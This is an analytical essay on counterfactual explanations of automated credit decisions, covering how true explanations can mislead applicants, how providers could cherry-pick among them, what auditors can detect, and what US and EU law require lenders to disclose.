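Wachter and colleagues give an example in which one rule produces two counterfactuals. An early expert system recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit, and the rule requires both. The system would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower, and it would not have recommended it without the deficit either. These counterfactuals don't conflict, because both follow from the same rule.

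Counterfactuals seem to conflict partly because people read them as instructions. "Leave your debt as it is" only describes the altered input, though it sounds like advice against paying the debt off. The refused applicant could make both changes at once and would score 8.

In some models, following both would fail. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a model with three yes/no features A₁, A₂ and A₃, coded as 1 or 0. Its score is

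A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃

and its decision is positive if the score is at least 1. For a case in which all three features are 1, changing any one of them reverses the decision, but some of the changes cancel out:

| Features changed to 0 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Positive |
| A₁ | 0 | Negative |
| A₃ | 0 | Negative |
| A₁ and A₃ | 1 | Positive |

Someone who wanted a negative decision and made both changes would get the original decision again. Both counterfactuals are still true, because each describes a case in which only one feature changes. They conflict only in practice, if she combines them.

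The two sentences about the loan do conflict if each claims to give *the* reason for the refusal, or the only way to get the loan. But both are then false, because there are four minimal change sets. Giving only one counterfactual hides the conflict, but it is still false to claim that it is the only way to get the loan.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply to the Rashomon criticism by arguing that having several explanations is not necessarily a problem, because a provider can rank them by relevance. In one of their examples, a simulated advertiser targets a 34-year-old Facebook user with an advertisement for people over 50. The model estimates a 42% chance that the user is over 50, just above the cut-off of 41.1%. The advertiser would not have targeted this user if any one of five Likes had been missing: those for Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen and the website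 Brain Pickings. Each Like therefore gives a true counterfactual explanation, and together the five explanations show that the case was close.

They then rank explanations by how familiar the pages are likely to be. For another user, the first explanation found without this ranking involved two pages with under 4,000 Likes each, one about the spelling of "they're", "their" and "there". With the ranking, the first explanation involved Star Trek and a breast cancer campaign, each with over 11,000 Likes.

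This seems a good answer to the complaint that there are too many explanations, but it does not settle what a recipient will conclude if she sees only the top one.

### What a speaker implies by saying no more

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in his 1967 lectures how people convey more than their words mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating and therefore giving as much information as the conversation needs. In one of his examples, a teacher recommends a former student for a philosophy job by writing only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. Readers conclude that the student is no good at philosophy, because a teacher who thought otherwise would have said so.

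A refused applicant can reason about her lender in the same way. The lender knows its own model, so she can't assume it left something out because it didn't know. If other features had mattered, or if she could have got the loan another way, a cooperative lender would presumably have told her.

The word "if" encourages this too. A child who hears "if you finish your homework, you can watch television" understands that there will be no television otherwise, although that does not follow logically from the sentence. Linguists call this inference conditional perfection.

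One of Grice's tests for such implications is whether the speaker can cancel them without contradicting herself. The lender could write, "You would have got the loan with a higher income and more savings, and there were other ways too." The second half doesn't contradict the first, so the first half only implies, and doesn't state, that there were no other ways. The lender's letter can therefore be true even if what it implies is false.

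Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, build a formal account of causal explanation on a theory of conversation like this. Experiments also suggest that people infer more from an explanation than it states. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference from explanation*, found that people who knew how the possible causes of an event combined could infer from an explanation whether the cited cause was normal, and that people who knew whether it was normal could infer how the causes combined.

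Such inferences can be useful. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants tried to work out the rule behind the outcomes of random draws from urns. Those who also saw judgements about which draws had caused the outcomes got significantly closer to the rule than those who saw only the outcomes. A selective explanation can therefore teach people about what it leaves out, at least when the selection follows patterns of human judgement. But a lender's software may pick "income and savings" because of how it scales the two features, and an applicant who assumes a person chose them for her benefit will draw the wrong conclusions.

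A loan applicant who sees one true counterfactual might wrongly conclude that the features it doesn't mention did not matter, that they can safely change, or that there was no other way to get the loan.

### "The other features did not matter"

If the lender tells the refused applicant only about income and savings, she may wrongly conclude that her debt and age played no part. Debt and age each carry 2 points, twice as many as savings, and changing both would have got her the loan with the same income and savings.

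This mistake matters most for characteristics that the law protects, such as race. Wachter and colleagues point out that if a counterfactual changes someone's race, her treatment depends on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. Their model of law students' grades used race as an input for every student, but its counterfactuals changed race only for Black students.

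Age illustrates the asymmetry in the loan model. "Debt and age" is a minimal change set, so the lender would still have refused the applicant if only her debt had been lower. She would have scored 2, whereas a younger applicant with the same lower debt and an otherwise identical record would have scored 4. The decision therefore depended on her age. "Income and savings" is just as true, but she cannot learn from it whether age mattered.

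Changing only her age would not reveal the problem either, since she would score 2 and the lender would still refuse her. To show that age played no part in the refusal, someone would have to establish that no minimal change set includes it.

The presence of a characteristic in a counterfactual shows that the decision depends on it only if the search excludes unnecessary changes. "Income, savings and age" is a valid counterfactual with 6 points, but the change in age is superfluous, so its presence proves nothing. Wachter and colleagues note that even a necessary change of race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because using race may be legally justified.

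In Dandl and Molnar's credit example, four of the ten counterfactuals change the applicant's sex from female to male, which they take as a sign of gender bias in the model. If the bank sent her only the first counterfactual, which gives her a skilled job and a shorter loan, she would have no reason to suspect bias, even if the bank wasn't trying to hide it.

Methods designed for recourse make this more likely. They often exclude changes that a person can't make, such as changes to race or sex. Barocas and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations may hide that a decision depended largely on race and lead people to believe that it depended on things they could control. Excluding race is sensible if the applicant wants to know what to do next, but the explanation then can't show whether the lender discriminated. Wachter and colleagues think that large-scale statistical analysis is a better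 way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

### "There is no other way"

The applicant may also think she has to meet both conditions in the letter. Suppose she could raise her income above £40,000 but could not save £10,000. She might give up, although paying off her debt instead would bring her to 5 points.

In a more realistic case, Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model on LendingClub data and listed all the explanations for two loans that a simulated lender refused. Their procedure replaces a feature's value with the average. The first loan had six explanations and the second had 15, but the only one they shared was that the loan amount was too large. If the lender gave only that explanation, the two applicants would receive the same letter. Yet the second could also have got the loan with an average income and no other change, whereas the first would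 have needed something else as well, such as a longer credit history.

A counterfactual can also lead people to overlook other outcomes. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a borrower wants only a low-interest loan. If she receives a counterfactual for a loan at a high rate, she may conclude that she can't get a lower rate.

The advisers in Upadhyay and colleagues' experiment who thought they had no choice but to follow a slow counterfactual made this mistake in practice.

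### "The other features can safely change"

This third mistake doesn't affect the refused applicant in the loan model, because she meets none of the four conditions and so has no points to lose. If she raises her income and savings, she will get the loan whatever happens to her debt and age.

An applicant can lose points she already has while acting on a counterfactual. Suppose she has savings above £10,000 but meets no other condition, so she scores 1. The lender tells her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan with an income above £40,000. She spends her savings on a training course and finds a job that pays £42,000. She now has 3 points for income and none for savings, so the lender refuses her again.

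The applicant in Barocas and colleagues' example could make the same mistake by moving to a better-paid job without knowing that the model also gives higher scores for staying in one job for a long time.

The letter could also make her task look harder than it is. If she stays and waits for a raise, her income and her time in the job both go up, so she may need a smaller raise than the one in the counterfactual.

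Wachter and colleagues' definition guards against this mistake by requiring that all other variables remain constant. But their sample explanation, which says the applicant would have got a loan with an income of £45,000, omits this condition. A lender that copied the sample would not warn its customers that the explanation may not hold if other variables change.

A complete list of minimal counterfactuals would correct the first two mistakes but not this one, because it does not show which features have to stay as they are. This was the problem for the applicant who turned 60 while paying off her debt.

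### What do people actually infer?

Few studies have asked what people conclude from the features a counterfactual leaves out. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* describes the results of user tests of counterfactuals in general as mixed and sometimes inconclusive.

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) comes closest to testing the first mistake. Participants looked at pictures of animals and counterfactual versions of them, and tried to work out which features a model was using. Twenty-nine participants said they considered the background irrelevant because they saw no change in it, although its colour had changed slightly. They did infer irrelevance from an apparent lack of change, but they had seen more than one counterfactual and could have been right that the background was irrelevant.

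Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an application to raise a credit card limit. All nine understood that the changes in a counterfactual had to happen together, but seven thought the features in the smallest change were the most important for the original decision. In the loan model, someone who reasoned this way from "income and savings" would rank savings above debt and age, even though savings carries the fewest points of all.

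Four of the nine also inferred a feature's effect on the decision from the direction in which it had to change. That inference would be correct in the loan model, but not in every model. One of the four assumed that the effect would continue if the feature changed further. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model in which this assumption would be wrong. It favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waited too long would hurt their chances.

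The same participant treated a feature's absence from the counterfactual as information. The number of loans did not have to increase in the counterfactual, and the participant took this as evidence that the number of loans had helped the applicant.

These interviews show how such mistakes can arise but not how common they are. The questions may also have encouraged the mistakes. The researchers asked which three features had the biggest impact and told participants to use only the explanation in front of them, so participants could only guess or object to the question.

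A larger experiment suggests that counterfactuals mislead less than some alternatives. Xuan, Small and colleagues (*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, 2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for predictions of disease risk. For each kind, participants judged one statement that the explanation gave enough information to assess and one that it did not, and could answer "cannot infer". They understood charts of feature importance and plots of the decision boundary better than counterfactuals, but were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. Across the explanations, people who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation didn't give enough information.

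Bove's study of loan explanations gives some evidence that people don't make the first mistake. Most participants who saw only one counterfactual added their own reasons for the refusal, so they did not treat the explanation as complete. They may have distrusted the lender or known what lenders usually care about. Grice's reasoning applies only if the listener expects the speaker to be helpful, and an applicant may not expect that of a company that has just turned her down.

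People may also draw conclusions about the world from an explanation of a model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two experiments with 364 participants in total. Counterfactual explanations made people more likely to think that the features a system used were causes in the real world. Reminding participants that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causal, weakened the effect.

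That result suggests a short warning can help. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi also tested a chatbot that told people when a question went beyond the explanation they had, said why, and offered another explanation that could answer it. In a study with 316 participants, the chatbot made people significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. But the study used two other kinds of explanation, so it is only indirect evidence about counterfactuals.

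A lender could easily add a warning such as, "This is one of several ways you could have got the loan, and it assumes that nothing else about your application changes." This would correct the implication that there is no other way and warn the applicant with savings not to spend them. But the applicant who can't save £10,000 still wouldn't learn from it that she could pay off her debt instead.

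## How much freedom does a provider have, and can biased selection be detected?

A true counterfactual can mislead an applicant even if her lender means well, but a lender could also choose one in order to mislead her. For example, a lender that would rather not tell the refused applicant that her age counted against her can send her one of the two minimal change sets that leave age out, and everything in the letter will be true.

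A provider can nearly always leave a particular feature out of an explanation. It has to mention the feature only if every successful change includes it, which would mean that the feature's present value guarantees the decision by itself. No feature does so in the loan model, and few would in a model with dozens of features. However, an explanation that omits the feature may require more of the recipient. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, imagine a bank that prefers one demographic group for no good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan as a member of that group, but it tells her instead that she would have got it with twice the income.

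### Choosing among ten methods

A provider can get this freedom by choosing among existing methods, without tampering with any software. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much freedom this gives. They trained two models, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a neural network, on each of 40 public datasets. They explained 200 decisions per model with ten counterfactual methods and two methods of other kinds. Those two were Anchors, which gives a rule under which the decision stays the same, and SHAP, which scores features by their Shapley values. This produced 192,000 explanations.

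In one case, a model predicts that a 26-year-old widow in a census dataset earns less than $50,000. One method found no counterfactual for her. A version of NICE that tries to change few features raised only her capital gains. DiCE changed her capital gains and her age. Another method changed several features, including her age to 39, her sex to male and her education to a master's degree. A provider that wanted to hide the role of sex could use NICE or DiCE, and one that wanted to draw attention to education could use the last method.

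Brughmans and colleagues use two measures of this freedom. Relative feature exclusion is the share of features that at least one of the available explanations leaves out. Relative feature span is the share that at least one of them mentions. If F is the set of all features and E₁, …, Eₙ are the sets that the n explanations mention, then

exclusion = 1 − |E₁ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ| / |F|

span = |E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ| / |F|

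Suppose the lender in the loan example had two methods, one returning income and debt and the other income and age. It could leave out debt, age or savings but not income, so the exclusion would be 75%. It could mention income, debt or age but not savings, so the span would also be 75%. With all four minimal change sets to choose from, both measures would be 100%.

These are the averages over the 40 datasets, with ranges where the two models differed:

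| Explanations to choose from | Features the provider could leave out | Features it could bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Four methods that aim only for small changes | 97–98% | 36–37% |
| Six methods that also aim for plausibility | 98–99% | 58–59% |
| All ten counterfactual methods | 99.6% | 62–63% |
| All ten, plus Anchors and SHAP | 99.8–99.9% | 73–74% |

The span differed greatly between datasets, from about 20% to 100%, and neither the number of features nor the model's accuracy explained much of the difference. The span also depended on the type of method. Methods that aim for plausibility often start from a real person who got the other decision, and so change many features at once. The type of model hardly mattered. Datasets with a high span for the random forest also had a high span for the neural network, with a correlation above 99%.

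### How much of this is real freedom?

The exclusion figure tends to be high whenever a method changes few features. With one method, it is the share of features left unchanged. The version of NICE that aims for few changes altered 14% to 16% of features on average, so that method alone could produce a figure of about 85%. If each of the ten methods had picked its average number of features at random, more than 99.9% of features would be missing from at least one explanation. The 99.6% therefore doesn't show that the methods disagree to an unusual degree.

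It is still good evidence that a provider can avoid almost any single feature, since avoiding a feature requires only one valid counterfactual without it. Unnecessary changes don't inflate the figure either, because if a valid counterfactual leaves out age, removing its unnecessary changes gives a minimal one that also leaves out age.

However, unnecessary changes can inflate the span. For the widow, the method labelled GeCo changed marital status, race, age, country of origin and a survey weight, which went from 195,693 to 195,695. That two-unit change is very unlikely to have affected the prediction, but the survey weight still counts as a feature that the provider could bring in. GeCo changed about 74% of features on average, though Brughmans and colleagues ran it through an option in the DiCE software, so the original program might do better. The span therefore reflects both real differences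 in how a decision can be reversed and differences in how well the algorithms avoid unnecessary changes.

The averages are also hard to reconcile. GeCo alone changed 74% of features, but all ten methods together supposedly covered only 62% to 63%. That would be impossible if both averages were taken over the same cases, so they presumably cover different cases, perhaps because some methods often found no counterfactual.

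Both measures treat features one at a time, but a provider may have to avoid several together to hide something. In the census data, a provider that hid sex but showed a change from "wife" to "husband" would still reveal that sex mattered. In the loan model, the lender can leave out any one feature, so the exclusion is 100%, but it can't leave out both income and debt, because every minimal change set includes at least one of them.

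Income and debt together are one of the refusal's three sufficient reasons. By the hitting-set duality, a provider can leave a whole group of features out of its explanation unless the group contains a sufficient reason. A lender that used age, sex and nationality could keep all three out of its letter unless they alone guaranteed the refusal, whatever the applicant earned or owed. The average exclusion of 99.6% does not measure how often a group of features is enough to guarantee a decision.

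### Whose interests does the choice serve?

Having many explanations to choose from can be useful. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context, such as a company debugging its own model, the provider and recipient of an explanation want the same thing. Their interests conflict in an adversarial context, as when a bank refuses a loan and the customer suspects discrimination.

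Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features, using one model. This variety would help a developer looking for faults, but it also lets a bank that expects a complaint pick whichever counterfactual gives the least ground for complaint. The customer can't object that the bank picked the wrong counterfactual, because nobody has a principled way to say which is right.

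The same two parties can be in a cooperative and an adversarial context at once. A lender and an applicant may both want her to qualify next year, so the lender has good reason to send her a counterfactual she can act on. But if her age counted against her, only she gains from finding out. Bordt and colleagues' distinction therefore applies better to the recipient's purpose in using an explanation than to the whole relationship.

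Barocas and colleagues argue that partial disclosure gives the provider power even if it doesn't seek it, because a short explanation has to leave things out and the provider must decide which. A lender that offers several interest rates also has to decide which rate its counterfactual should lead to. It could ask the applicant, choose the rate it thinks is right for her, or choose the rate that earns it the most. To choose well for her, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans. Collecting this information to respect her autonomy would invade her privacy.

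Providers might also want to avoid liability, promote a belief or make money, as Goethals and colleagues discuss. An employer could tell a job applicant that he would have got an interview if he had known how to program in Python, next to an advertisement for a Python course. It could also give advice that is easy to follow to the applicants it likes and harder advice to the others, which would be discrimination even if the model treated everyone fairly. These scenarios are imagined, and Goethals and colleagues don't report any company doing this.

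The choice may often have no motive behind it. Brughmans and colleagues cite interviews by Krishna and others in which 84% of practitioners said they ran into disagreeing explanations in their daily work. They had no principled way to choose between them, so they used the method they knew best.

### What counts as cherry-picking?

To say that a provider chose unfairly, we need to know what it should have chosen. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines this using a selection rule. The rule specifies which models and methods the provider uses, how it scores the resulting counterfactuals and how it breaks ties. This puts the candidates in a strict order, and a provider cherry-picks if it shows any candidate other than the top one.

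Their example is a woman with a temporary job whose loan application fails. The provider has five valid counterfactuals:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | Female | Temporary | 30 | | |
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
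| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the provider's rule is to change as few features as possible, candidate 1 comes first, and showing any other is cherry-picking. But candidate 1 reveals that gender mattered. After looking at the list, the provider could claim that its rule had always been to minimise the scaled distance. That puts candidate 3 first, which leaves gender unchanged. Both rules are standard, so an outsider has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

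As with the ideal-point method, the scaling depends on which candidates are on the list, so a provider could change the winner by adding or removing a candidate that nobody would see. For example, adding a copy of candidate 2 with an income of €45,000 would put candidate 1 ahead of candidate 3.

Whether a choice counts as cherry-picking under this definition depends entirely on the rule. In the earlier loan example, one set of costs made "debt and age" the lowest-cost change. A lender that used those costs but sent "income and debt" would be cherry-picking. If it had first announced that it never suggests changes to age, "income and debt" would rank first, and the same letter would follow the rule. Hinns and colleagues assume that the rule is sound and that the provider didn't choose it to get a particular result, but they leave open what makes a rule fair.

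The definition also doesn't depend on intention. Under it, a lender is cherry-picking if it shows the second-ranked counterfactual, whether because of a programming error or because the applicant would find it easier to act on. This makes cherry-picking easier to check for, but finding it doesn't prove bad faith.

### What can an auditor detect?

Hinns and colleagues consider an outside auditor with three levels of access:

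| Access | What the auditor has | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The stated models, methods, scoring rule, code and random seeds | Whether the stated procedure puts this explanation first |
| Partial | Only some of these, for example the code without the seeds | Whether the explanation looks like a normal result of the procedure |
| Explanations only | The counterfactuals that people received | Whether they fit what the provider says about its model |

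A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, so rerunning the program with the same seed gives the same result.

To test auditing with full access, Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE on the census data with ten seeds, which gave ten candidates per person. Their hypothetical provider secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to choose the closest candidate, the auditor could catch it because some of its explanations were not the closest. When it claimed to choose the candidate with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten cases, but would have found eight in the first 100.

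The difference comes from ties, because candidates rarely have exactly the same distance but often change the same number of features. If three candidates each change two features, the provider can pick the one that suits it without breaking its stated rule.

The result also shows that an audit can be too small to detect biased selection. If 8% of a provider's explanations break its rule, a random sample of ten will contain none of them about 43% of the time. An auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Auditors could examine that many in most audits, but an applicant who has only her own letter could not.

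An auditor with partial access has to allow for chance. Hinns and colleagues varied the model's seed 50 times and DiCE's seed 50 times. They ran each of these 100 versions twice on the same 500 people, once with all features free to change and once with the sensitive ones fixed. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one.

A complete search could never give that result. Every counterfactual that leaves the sensitive features alone is also available to the unrestricted search, so the best restricted one can't beat the best overall. But this version of DiCE changes one randomly chosen feature, then two, and so on, and stops at the first counterfactual that works. Fixing some features can help it avoid useless changes. An auditor who expects a biased selection to look worse may therefore find that it looks better.

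Changing the seed also changed the average distance and plausibility of the explanations, often by more than the restriction did. These measures varied even more between versions of DiCE. Hinns and colleagues conclude that quality scores such as sparsity and proximity can't be used to detect cherry-picking reliably.

That seems right for quality scores, but an auditor with many explanations could simply count how often each feature appears. Suppose unrestricted runs change the applicant's sex in 5% of explanations. The chance that 500 independent explanations would all leave it unchanged is less than one in a billion. Hinns and colleagues did not test this, and it would catch only a provider that hid the restriction. If the lender openly leaves out sex because applicants can't act on it, the auditor already knows why it never appears.

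An auditor who has only the explanations can do much less. If the provider has said nothing about its model or its selection rule, she can't rule out that some procedure would have ranked each explanation first. But she may catch a false claim about the model. In one of Hinns and colleagues' examples, an income above €50,000 helps one gender and hurts the other. A linear model can't do this, because each feature always pushes the decision in the same direction. Applicants who compared their letters could tell that the provider's claim to use a linear model was false. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) argues that one user can't trust a single explanation from a remote system, but that users who pool their observations may spot inconsistencies.

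### Reproducing an explanation is not enough

Suppose that 70% of DiCE's runs for an applicant return a counterfactual that mentions her age. A provider that tries ten random seeds then has a 97% chance of getting at least one counterfactual that doesn't. It sends her that one and gives the auditor the code and the seed. The auditor runs the code and gets the same explanation, but this doesn't reveal that the provider tried other seeds.

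She has confirmed that the stated procedure can produce the explanation, but nothing the provider gave her shows the other nine runs. Hinns and colleagues call this withholding omittance. A provider could do the same without varying the random seed, by trying several distance measures, constraints or methods and reporting only the one it liked. Even full access, as they define it, covers only what the provider chooses to state.

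The auditor could run the other seeds herself. If most of them gave explanations that mention age, she would know that the one in the letter was unusual. She still wouldn't know whether the provider had looked at the others, since a provider that ran the program only once would get an explanation that doesn't mention age 30% of the time.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the provider's choices beforehand instead of trying to detect bias afterwards. The provider should state its whole selection rule, including how it breaks ties. It should use seeds declared in advance, or combine the results from several seeds. It should also state how long the search may run, preferably as a number of steps rather than as a time limit, because a faster computer would examine more candidates in the same time. For sectors such as banking, they want common standards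 for distance measures, constraints, models and methods.

These measures would stop a lender from trying ten seeds and keeping one, as long as it had to declare the seed before seeing the application. For small models, exact solvers like those of Ignatiev and colleagues could restrict the lender further, since a complete search finds the smallest change without relying on a random seed. The lender would still need a fixed rule for choosing between equally small changes.

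A rule for choosing explanations can be biased even if it is fixed in advance. A lender could test many settings on past applicants, pick those whose explanations rarely mention age, and declare them as its rule for the coming year. An auditor could then reproduce every letter and find no breach. A common standard would make this harder for an individual lender, but whoever writes the standard would have the same choice. If a banking standard excluded age and sex because applicants can't change them, banks that followed it would not be cherry-picking, but their letters would never tell an applicant that her age or sex had counted against her.

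Goethals and colleagues want people affected by the decisions to have a say in such standards. Until standards exist, they think regulators should at least make providers disclose their methods and settings. Brughmans and colleagues want providers to document their choices, starting with the training data, and submit their reasons to a third party. The third party would judge whether the provider had considered the recipient's interests, which a program that reruns the code can't do.

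A lender may refuse to show anyone its model, which would hinder many of these checks. *ExpProof* (2025) proposes a cryptographic solution. The lender commits to one model in a way that would expose any later switch. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows without revealing the model that a predefined algorithm correctly computed the explanation from it. This would rule out a made-up explanation or a secret second model, but it can't show that the predefined algorithm was a good choice.

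Bordt and colleagues think that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly. She could choose her own cases and compare the decisions for different groups. In the loan model, she would have to vary debt along with age to find that age matters, but she would not need to know which counterfactuals the lender had sent.

Querying the model is a better way for an auditor to spend time detecting discrimination than checking letters. It does little for the applicant, who usually can't query the model and still needs to know what to do next. Bordt and colleagues say the explanations are useless once someone can query the model. That is true for an auditor looking for bias, but too strong as a claim about everyone.

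Barocas and colleagues propose that, besides disclosing how it generates explanations, a lender might have a fiduciary duty to choose them in the applicant's best interests, as a lawyer must act in a client's. The lender then could not pick an interest rate for its own profit or leave age out of an explanation to avoid a complaint. It would still have to guess whether the applicant could more easily save £10,000 or pay off her debt.

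## How many reasons does the law require?

The fiduciary duty is only a proposal, but the law already requires lenders to explain refusals. US law comes closest to a selection rule, because it makes lenders disclose their main reasons and describes two ways of finding them. EU law gives people a right to an explanation but largely doesn't specify its form.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

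The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must give her specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. Regulation B requires the statement of reasons to include the principal reason or reasons. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

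The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, also publishes an official interpretation of it. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders don't have to give any particular number of reasons, but more than four are "not likely to be helpful", so lenders commonly stop at four. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law, does set a limit. A lender that used a credit score must name up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the applicant's credit. The lender must still give its reasons for the refusal, so the applicant may receive two lists.

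The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, even if the applicant can't see why they matter, as with the CFPB's example of the age of her car. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

A reason in this sense is the name of a factor, without a threshold or even a direction. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have been in their job for two to four years. An applicant given the reason "length of employment" would not know whether she had been there too long or not long enough.

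In the loan example, the lender could list "income, debt, age and savings" as its reasons. The applicant would learn that her age counted against her, which she could not learn from the counterfactual about income and savings. However, she would not learn which combinations of changes would have been enough for approval.

A lender that sent only that counterfactual might also break the law. Debt and age each carry twice as many points as savings. If either was a principal reason, the lender may not leave it out, even though everything in the letter is true. Regulation B therefore restricts the omissions that counterfactuals make easy, but how much depends on what makes a reason "principal".

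The requirement is clear when a lender automatically refuses anyone with a certain fact on their record, such as a bankruptcy. The lender must disclose that fact, and a counterfactual would have to include it too, since no other change could reverse the decision.

### Two ways to measure a shortfall

For scoring systems, the CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average. The reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. The lender can use the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or for all applicants.

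Here is an invented case with two factors and a pass mark of 44:

| | Income | Employment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Average at or just above the pass mark | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Average for all applicants | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | **20** | 10 | |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 10 | **15** | |

Her main weakness is income if the lender compares her with people who just passed, but employment if it compares her with everyone who applied. The lender would probably list both if there were only two factors, but with 20, the choice of comparison could decide which four appear in the letter.

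The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either comparison. This standard is loose because the two comparisons can give different results. The interpretation also does not require a lender to use the same comparison for every applicant.

Neither comparison produces a counterfactual. If the applicant raised her income score to 30, the average for people who just passed, her total would be 35 and the lender would still refuse her. If she raised her employment score to 20, the average for all applicants, her total would be 30. Even with the overall average on both factors, she would have only 40 points.

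She would pass with 30 points for income and 15 for employment, because the averages of people who passed add up to a passing total. But from a letter that lists "income" and "employment", she can't tell how much either must improve or whether she needs both. She could also pass by changing one factor, with 39 points for income or 34 for employment, if the lender awards that many. Both comparisons measure her against other people rather than against an altered version of her own application, so neither tests whether one change would be enough.

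Her reasons can therefore change because different people applied. In the loan model, there are only two ways to score exactly 4 points: income with savings, or debt with age. Suppose that the lender compares her with applicants who scored exactly 4. She has no points, so her shortfall on each factor equals their average:

| How those applicants reached 4 points | Income | Debt | Age | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
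| 80% by debt and age | 0.6 | **1.6** | **1.6** | 0.2 |
| 80% by income and savings | **2.4** | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.8** |

A lender that gives two reasons would give her "debt and age" in the first case and "income and savings" in the second, even though her application and the model are the same in both. Her four minimal change sets are also the same. Other applicants may affect which set is closest, but not whether each set is valid.

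The example also shows how a lender could comply without mentioning age. The interpretation has no cut-off between principal and minor reasons, so a lender could argue that a shortfall of 0.4 was minor.

Counterfactuals and principal reasons can also differ when a lender decides in stages. If an applicant fails an automated score, the reasons she is given must come from that score, even if passing would only have sent her file to an employee for review. A counterfactual for the scoring model would then show her only how to reach that review.

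### What is in force in the United States

In 2022 the CFPB told lenders using complex algorithms that they could not excuse a failure to give accurate reasons by saying that their technology was too complicated or opaque (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The following year it warned lenders that they may rely on the checklist of common reasons on its sample forms only if the reasons they tick are specific and were the principal ones (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

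The CFPB withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of others. It said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new circular on algorithms from May 2026, but the description matches the withdrawn 2022 document so closely that Liput may have confused the two.

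The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its official interpretation. Lenders must still accurately describe the factors they scored, which they can't do if they can't tell which factors their model relied on. But enforcement may be weaker. The CFPB said in the same notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require, partly because other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers.

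The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, restricts special credit programmes, and removes the "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a practice that looked neutral but disadvantaged a protected group.

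Removing the effects test may make the reasons given to each applicant more important. A statistical difference between groups counts for less by itself under the amended regulation, so an applicant has more need to know whether the lender used a protected characteristic in her case. But a letter that lists age as a reason would not prove discrimination, because the law lets lenders consider age in certain scoring systems.

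### The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in the case of the woman who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract. The credit assessment company had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. It had also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, even though it had assessed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

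The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data it used, and the company can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse not to explain. Neither the bare algorithm nor a detailed account of every step would be adequate.

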